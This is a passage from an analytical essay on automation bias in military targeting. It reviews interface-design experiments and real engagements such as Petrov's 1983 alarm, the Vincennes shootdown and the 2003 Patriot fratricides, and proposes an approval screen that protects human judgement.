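Designers can change each part of the exchange between person and machine in the drone and aircraft experiments, including what the screen shows, when it shows it and what happens if the person does nothing. Researchers have tested many of these choices, a few with military tasks but most with doctors, pilots or members of the public.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of relying on machines, distinguishes two failures that a screen might prevent. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. A supervisor who never enlarges the picture of the truck may have the weak kind. One who has noticed the unequal tubes but approves the strike only because the screen shows 94 per cent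 may have the strong kind. Most designs try to make people look at the evidence, which helps less when the supervisor has already seen it.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

A supervisor who has read the label "rocket launcher" may search the picture for signs of one. If the screen hides the label until the supervisor has answered, the answer depends on the picture alone. The answer also adds to the record of this supervisor's past doubts.

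Even experts struggle to ignore a machine's answer once they have seen it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's score. When the score was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

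Hiding the AI's answer at first reduces this effect but has drawbacks. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, on medical diagnosis, seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy but also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who judged first either stuck to their first answer or came to trust the AI too much, depending on whether it had agreed with them.

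The most detailed results come from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

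A comparison group had no AI. Some of the other participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest had to answer first and then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
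|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without an AI still did much better on those meals, so the steps undid less than half of the damage from bad suggestions. Overall scores were almost the same with and without a forcing step, which implies that people who took one made slightly less use of good suggestions and were right about 67 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72 per cent for the others. That trade-off is worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion means bombing a farmer, but not if all mistakes are equally serious.

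Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing steps, so the experiment cannot show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants who took a forcing step rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The more people trusted and liked their version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An army that chose its targeting screen by asking operators which they preferred could therefore end up with the one that protects their judgement least.

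Judging first did not protect the participants in the drone experiments, but they had seen each picture for less than a second. Romeo and Conti report that people who had longer to look before seeing the AI's answer trusted their own judgement more, while those who had less time to decide afterwards were influenced more by it. If a supervisor has 72 seconds to decide, hiding the label for the first 40 would probably protect them better than hiding it for the first five.

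### Approval and veto

The choice between approval and veto matters most when a supervisor is distracted or can't decide. Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception".

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, a study of people controlling several simulated drones. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two. This fits Saad and Meyer's (2025) finding that people who only supervised automation contributed less.

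Operators who must consent to a machine's action can still approve it without noticing a problem. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Each descent included a conflict, either within the air traffic controller's instructions or between those instructions and what the automation proposed to do. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

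Whether it is better to give the supervisor a veto or to require approval depends on which mistake is worse. In the earlier truck example, the less accurate machine flagged 190 launchers and 40 other vehicles. If the supervisor fails to respond to one flag in ten, or 19 launchers and 4 other vehicles, the unit attacks all 23 under the veto design and spares them all under the approval design. If a false engagement is nine times as bad as sparing a launcher, the total harm is 4 × 9 = 36 with a veto and 19 with approval. For the apparent missile heading for a ship, where failing to fire is four times as bad as firing at something harmless, the same counts give a total harm of 4 with a veto and 19 × 4 = 76 with approval.

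A single rule for every weapon would therefore be a mistake. Requiring a supervisor's approval before firing suits the truck case, but a defensive gun with only seconds to act should fire unless a supervisor vetoes it. A targeting cell that switched from approval to veto to save time would accept many more false engagements whenever its supervisors fell behind.

### Evidence instead of a recommended action

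An interface can show the supervisor evidence, such as "tracked vehicle, four tubes, engine warm", or a recommendation, such as "engage". A recommendation combines an identification with a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that judgment may be the software designers'. When the screen shows evidence, the supervisor applies the commander's threshold for engaging.

Two older experiments with military tasks support showing operators the evidence. In one, *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury gave people a simulated air defence task with an aid that provided information about an aircraft's identity, a recommendation about whether to engage it, or both. All the aids helped about equally when they were right. When the aids were wrong, performance fell least among people who had only the information.

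*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested 18 people on a simulation of matching targets to weapons. When the automation was usually reliable, its occasional errors harmed performance more for people given recommendations than for people given organised information. When it was less reliable, both kinds of aid harmed performance. Organised information is therefore safer than a recommendation mainly when most of the information is right. If a sensor reports a cold tractor engine as a hot launcher engine, the supervisor will start from a false fact with either kind of aid.

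Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study of hiring decisions in which dashboards that condensed the data heavily made people check less, although their decisions did not get worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites as an example of the opposite approach a study in which software divided a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit. The users became better at checking and correcting the analysis.

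A screen can make an operator more likely to attack even if it doesn't recommend attacking. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the final report of a Canadian military research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which soldiers were enemies. Before some patrols they read that there was a general threat. This made them more likely to report enemies, and slightly more likely to mistake friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies, although the second effect was statistically marginal. If the rankings on Maven's target lists act like a threat warning, supervisors should identify each object before they see its ranking.

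### Confidence and known reliability

A supervisor who knows only that a system is usually right has no reason to trust one result more than another. A confidence display should help by showing which results are weak. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the instructors knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change as conditions changed.

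The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. In this civil aviation task, though, a pilot can feel within moments whether a response to ice has worked, while a supervisor who destroys a truck may never find out what it was.

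The Canadian project tested an aid closer to combat use. When a soldier points a rifle at someone, the rifle's laser sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Bryant reports that participants in a simulation had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but relied on it appropriately once the researchers told them how reliable it was.

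For each level of the aid's reliability, the researchers used the signal detection theory described earlier to calculate the best cutoff for shooting, then compared each person's actual cutoff with it. This measures reliance better than counting how often people agreed with the aid, because it can reveal too little reliance as well as too much.

A follow-up experiment compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. People distinguished enemies from friends better when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display showed both its identification and its reliability than when the two were shown separately. A supervisor who has to open another window to learn that a label is unreliable is therefore likely to use the label less appropriately.

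These experiments took place in a modified computer game. The Canadians planned a follow-up field trial but abandoned it because they could not find an exercise that allowed proper comparisons. At one exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identifications, were helping to run the event and provided no data. An older study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, used real ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their view and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. The study tested the effects of poor vision and an unreliable aid but did not compare displays.

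Other results are less encouraging. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a prompt giving the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure did no better than an explanation alone. Romeo and Conti also cite a 2025 study in which feedback meant to correct people's trust did not help.

Even a well-designed display does harm if its number is wrong. The Air Force's experimental recogniser showed 90 per cent confidence when the true figure was about 25 per cent. If a supervisor then has an independent doubt with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, starting from 90 per cent leaves a 69 per cent chance of a target, while starting from 25 per cent leaves only about 8 per cent. A bright symbol or a large percentage would make this error worse. A safer display would show how often the system was right in tests under similar conditions, and would show no percentage if nobody had run such tests.

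### Explanations

An explanation should let a supervisor catch a mistake by showing what led to it. If software highlights the tubes as the reason for the label "rocket launcher", the supervisor knows where to look, but the highlight also draws attention away from the hay behind the cab. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which coloured maps showed radiologists the areas of a mammogram that were important to an AI's result. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

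In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations overloaded people, very simple ones left them the most vulnerable to bad advice, and offering several formats did not significantly help them spot mistakes. Explanations often raised trust without improving accuracy, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. "The four tubes are the same length" meets this condition because the supervisor can see at a glance that it is false. A page of the kind of legal reasoning Maven's language model drafts probably doesn't, since checking its conclusion that an attack is proportionate takes about as much work as judging the attack from scratch.

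The more detailed explanations in *Black Box Warfare* reduced algorithm aversion, but that helps only if the software's recommendations are good. An army that wants its officers to use a new system will find such explanations attractive, so it should test whether they also help officers reject the system's mistakes.

### Forced checks and delays

Forcing functions came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gives as examples checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring an alternative hypothesis before a doctor accepts a diagnosis. Applying the last of these to targeting would mean asking the supervisor what else the truck could be.

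*AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people who do not much enjoy demanding thought. This task is closer to Lavender's than the food task is, because both involve judging whether a person is dangerous, with no object in a picture to check. Forcing people to think longer may do little when they have no new information to consider.

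In the hiring study, telling people beforehand that the AI might make errors made them check more, and more thorough checking improved their decisions. Emphasising that they were responsible for the outcome had no significant effect. A red banner reading "You are responsible for this strike" may therefore help a later inquiry more than it helps protect the people in the truck.

The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this puts the duty on makers, although the workplace and the overseers also contribute to the bias. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias instead of only requiring awareness of it.

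Forced checks also take time and attention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can overload people, reduce their performance or make them trust the system less. A 30-second wait would use up more than a third of a 72-second decision. In air defence it could be fatal, because an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 9 kilometres in that time.

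Requiring an extra check only when the supervisor's first answer differs from the machine's would save time. In the truck example, the supervisor doubts 52.5 of the 230 flagged vehicles, or 23 per cent, so a one-minute check of each doubted vehicle would add an average of 14 seconds per flagged vehicle. These checks would miss mistakes that the supervisor and the machine share, as might happen if both rely on an outdated map, so the system would also have to select some targets on which they agree for random checks. Nobody knows how long such checks would remain effective. Participants in the food experiment saw only 13 meals with each design, whereas an operator who sees hundreds of targets a week may learn to click through every prompt.

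### A machine that declines to classify

Software can also return "unclear" when its evidence is weak. The supervisor then has no label to defer to and knows to examine the vehicle closely. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how to present such cases, using photographs from wildlife cameras. People judged the difficult photographs significantly better when they were told that the AI had declined to decide but were not shown its guess. A targeting screen that shows "unclear (launcher 55%)" may therefore lose much of the benefit by including the guess.

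People can also misread an "unknown" result. Suppose a patrol meets 100 people, of whom 60 are friendly soldiers, 30 are civilians and 10 are enemies. If the rifle-mounted aid recognises 95 per cent of the friendly soldiers and returns "unknown" for everyone else, the unknowns will be 3 friendly soldiers, 30 civilians and 10 enemies. Only 23 per cent of them are enemies, but a soldier who thinks of the aid as a way to tell friend from enemy may treat them all as hostile.

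"Unclear" can also mean several things. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four problems for software that combines reports from different sensors. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to another nearby object, the sources may contradict one another, or the object's type may be missing from the software's list.

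The transferable belief model, a mathematical alternative to ordinary probability, can keep some of these problems apart. It divides a total of 1 among sets of possibilities instead of single labels. For the truck, software might assign 0.5 to "launcher", 0.4 to "launcher or farm truck" and 0.1 to "none of the listed types". The 0.4 comes from evidence that fits both vehicles, such as the truck's size. To produce a single probability for a decision, the method discards the 0.1, splits the 0.4 equally and rescales:

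(0.5 + 0.4/2) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.78

A display showing only "launcher, 78%" would hide the reason for the uncertainty. The original numbers suggest that a picture from a better angle could resolve much of that uncertainty. A large number for "none of the listed types" would instead suggest that the software may never have learned to recognise this object, or that its sources conflict. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that such software should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users. This is a design proposal, not evidence that operators would make better decisions with the extra numbers.

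Another drawback of declining to answer is that every unclear case goes to a person, and bad weather could send a small team many cases at once. Declining only when the score is low is not enough, as the Air Force recogniser showed, so the software should also decline when the camera angle or the weather is outside the range it was tested on.

### An approval screen for the truck

The following screen combines the features with the best support. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and a few details are reasonable guesses.

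1. Before any vehicle appears, a strip along the top compares the current camera, angle and weather with those in the software's tests. Today they match. If they did not, the software would return "unclear" for every vehicle.

2. A picture of the truck appears without a label, score, priority or proposed weapon. The supervisor has to choose "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell". Some of the pictures in the queue show vehicles that the software has not flagged, so the supervisor cannot infer its answer from the fact that a picture has appeared.

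3. The supervisor chooses "can't tell" and circles the tubes. The screen saves this answer. The supervisor can add to it later but can't delete it.

4. The software's label now appears: "launcher". Instead of "94%", the screen shows that 83 of every 100 vehicles with this label in similar tests were launchers. It does not recommend an attack.

5. Because the two answers differ, the screen opens a close-up of the tubes next to a photograph of a real launcher from the same angle. The real launcher's tubes are all the same length. The supervisor can ask for another picture, send the case to a colleague, reject the target or approve it. Approval requires a short note about what else the truck could be and why the supervisor has ruled that out.

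6. The supervisor asks for a picture from the side. Until someone approves the target, no order can go to the rocket launcher's crew, even if the supervisor is called away. The commander's list shows "launcher, supervisor unsure, tubes of unequal length, new picture requested".

7. A drone sends the new picture five minutes later. It also appears without a label, and the supervisor judges it before the software does. From the side, the tubes have couplings at the ends and are open all the way through. The supervisor chooses "something else" and rejects the target.

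A ship's crew facing an apparent missile a few seconds away could not use most of this. They would need the strip showing tested conditions before switching the gun to automatic, and a stop control afterward. The rest of the screen should show only facts that could justify stopping, such as a reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder or a track that matches a scheduled airliner.

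## What happened in real engagements

Laboratory researchers know the right answer and can count how often people defer to a machine, but military investigators usually have only a single incident, perhaps some recordings, and the memories of people who now know how it ended. The best evidence comes from missile warning and air defence, where officers have received machine reports of incoming threats since the Cold War.

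| Case | What the machine showed | What the people believed | Time to decide | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Five American missiles launched | A false alarm | Minutes | The duty officer | No missiles arrived |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing steadily, with a code that civil and military aircraft both use | An Iranian fighter descending to attack | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The ship's captain, with his superior's agreement | 290 people on an airliner died |
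| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | A missile heading for the battery | The same | About a minute | The battery's crew | Two airmen died |
| Patriot and a US F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Possibly a ballistic missile | A few minutes at most | An officer who meant only to get ready | One pilot died |

### A Soviet missile warning in 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and then four more. Petrov recalled in later interviews that his screen showed the alert as highly reliable. Protocol required him to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he judged it a false alarm and waited for other evidence. No other evidence of an attack appeared, and no missiles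 arrived. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

Petrov later gave reasons for his doubt. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, had detected nothing. He also said he was never certain and had put the odds at about even.

The first of these reasons justified more doubt than even odds suggest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if Oko never missed a real attack, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. If only one real attack in a hundred would start with five missiles, while false alarms usually looked like that, the chance that this alarm was real falls to about 1 in 10,000. An officer can therefore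 reasonably doubt a reliable machine when it reports something very unlikely.

Waiting also left the decision open, because ground radars would have detected real warheads before they landed. Soviet leaders would then have had less time to respond, however.

This one success is weak evidence about human judgement. No American attack came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have been right every time. The story became public only in the 1990s, and the account of Petrov's reasons comes from his own recollections. He also had no authority to launch missiles. Several people above him would have had to believe the warning too, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

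Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 missile alarm mainly because the reported attack was too small to be real. That argument would have failed against an earlier false alarm. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how training data entered US missile-warning computers in 1979 and produced reports of a major Soviet attack. The United States began preparing to retaliate. An officer there could still have checked other sensors.

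### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments.

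Aegis, the ship's combat system, did not identify the aircraft as civilian, although some accounts claim that it did and that the crew ignored it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Operators could call up the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, along with the code from its transponder, a device that answers radio queries. The ship's recordings show a steady climb from 900 feet to 13,500 feet and a single transponder code throughout, 6760 in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use. The data fitted an airliner on a normal flight but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

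The crew first labeled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" because standing instructions told crews to identify every aircraft coming from Iran that way, a practice that Crist later moved to correct. An operator then announced that the aircraft had sent Mode II code 1100, which intelligence linked to Iran's F-14 fighters.

He had read this code on a separate device, which operators had to re-aim by hand as an aircraft moved. Fogarty concluded that he had aimed it at Flight 655 on take-off and did not move it for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner was well on its way to the ship, but the device was still aimed at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. Aegis never recorded a Mode II code from Flight 655. Another crew member nevertheless added the tag "F-14" to the track on the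 large screen, where a busy officer could have mistaken it for an identification made by Aegis.

Two officers raised or checked the possibility that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight had left 27 minutes late. Another officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to the captain, Will Rogers. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed it up.

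Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell over. He told his task force commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no reply.

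Rogers held his fire when Flight 655 was 20 miles away. At about 15 miles, an operator began reporting over the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers turned the firing key some 20 seconds later, when the aircraft was above 12,000 feet and still climbing.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an error that the Navy doctors who advised Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator might have read out the shrinking distance and listeners took it for altitude, or that he might have confused the two figures himself.

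Ding cites later research that blames too much information and awkward displays instead. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, and the small ones gave it as a number without showing whether it was rising. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at Aegis's contractor in the 1970s who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, told Ding that he had argued furiously for a rate-of-change indicator. His managers replied that space was limited, that operators already had a lot to read, and that the radar beam might make the figure unreliable. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended considering a display of "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

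Another explanation is a mix-up of track numbers. The crew first listed the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using for it. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* repeats the claim that Rogers asked about 4474 after the system had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, and that the crew correctly told him the jet was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but his timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported that their supposed F-14 had been flying at 445 knots, while the airliner's speed was about 385. They may have read the other aircraft's speed, but that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so this does not explain their altitude reports of around 7,800 feet.

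Three other crew members supported the operator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Crowe could not establish whether they had reached it independently. If they had picked it up from his reports on the voice circuit, their agreement added little evidence. An air controller remembered seeing 7,800 feet on a console. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

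### Whether the errors mattered

The three senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the F-14 label and the altitude probably did not change the outcome, because without those errors the aircraft would still have been unidentified, presumed hostile, and heading for the ship without answering.

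Crowe's argument relies heavily on a label that the crew applied to everything leaving Iran. Fogarty's own evidence suggests that even a real F-14 would probably not have been attacking. In the month before the shootdown, US ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft. Iran's air force had last made a confirmed attack on a ship in February, and investigators had no record of an F-14 bombing anything.

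But Rogers also had good reason to fear waiting. Iranian fighters had flown towards US ships during a sea battle in April. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back.

The frigate Sides was 18 miles away and had similar data. One of its operators judged that the aircraft was a flight carrying pilgrims and said he had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another officer decided the aircraft was no threat to the Sides and turned his attention elsewhere. A witness described people in the control room shouting about a commercial aircraft. Rogers's list of what he knew when he fired contains none of this, although he had tactical command of both ships.

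Fogarty found no negligence. The Secretary of Defense also ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Central Command had issued, according to the US Department of Defense report. Rogers had relied on his team, as captains must, and several team members had relied on one another. Reading one console twice, a few seconds apart, would have been enough to raise the doubt that could have saved the airliner.

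### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist and former air defence officer with more than 35 years' experience, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and unusual tracks are common. Early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use that mode.

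In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the army's pride in the results led it to trust the system too much. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the army cut training and used less experienced crews.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, so they fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

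The British inquiry found several other causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado fit that definition. The battery had not received one set of codes that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the aircraft around them.

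The crew had about a minute. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. They could not have known this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. But a crew that knew how broad the definition was might at least have asked whether Iraq had such a missile nearby. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules.

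### An order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone readied a launcher, which was supposed to give commanders a chance to check before firing. About ten days later, radio interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements told the batteries to ready their launchers. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant, and the first available launcher fired.

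The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, so it searched with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Standby had effectively put a human in the loop, but a single order moved him onto the loop without his realising it.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

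A system can produce results like these while making very few mistakes per flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

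The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control and criticised the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in exercises for years. With 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even a very rare failure was likely to occur at least once.

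The Air Force stopped allowing Patriot to fire without permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes but would often have left too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the restriction was never tested against one. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

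Patriot had also failed in the opposite way. In February 1991 it did not intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 US soldiers. Ding explains that a timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers had already written a fix, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. More freedom to override would have helped that crew only if they had known that the system was losing track of incoming missiles.

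### Lavender and Gospel

No public inquiry has examined Israel's use of Lavender or Gospel with access to recordings like those from the Vincennes. The main account of Lavender is Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, an article in the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. According to the officers, the software marked up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters early in the war in Gaza. The army approved wide use of the software after checking a few hundred names and finding that about 90 per cent were correct.

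The Israeli army disputes this. It told reporters that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A rule can require an independent examination while a hurried unit spends only 20 seconds on it, and those 20 seconds may be the last step after other people have spent hours on the same target. Similar stories from six officers are evidence of what happened in some units during one period, but they cannot establish how common it was. The army has better records but has not published them.

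The 90 per cent accuracy figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it came from comparing the software's results with analysts' own judgements, which could be wrong in the same way. Neither side has published how often reviewers rejected a name. If one name in ten was wrong and reviewers rejected almost none, that would be much stronger evidence that they approved names without properly checking them than the number of seconds they spent on each one.

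The available figures for Gospel, which recommends buildings and infrastructure as targets, concern output. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new system produced 100 a day, about half of which the army attacked. People may have rejected the other half, or the air force may have run out of time or aircraft. The army's website described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. This is a sensible aim for improving software, but if managers also judge analysts by how often they match the machine, analysts have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts.

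### Maven and the school in Minab

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the Maven system reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. No public figures show how many of Maven's targets people rejected, or how long they took to decide.

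The best-known mistake of that day is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 165 to 175, and more than 100 of the dead were children. The school stood next to an Iranian military base and had once been part of it. A New York Times analysis cited in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) dates the fence between them to some time from 2013 to 2016. Central Command created the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to officials' accounts in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, published by Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF).

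The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, years before the strike. The people who planned the strike never saw the note because the systems holding the information were not connected. On this account, the analyst's doubt was correct but had no effect on the strike.

How much AI contributed is unclear. Semafor's sources blame people, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Forecast International also questions early reports about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that an AI error was possible but hard to establish, because outsiders do not know what information the system received.

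If the agency's data were wrong, the mistake began before any software ranked the target. Semafor notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare new images with old ones to see the change. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. A slower campaign would have allowed more time for it, but people who trusted the old data might still not have asked.

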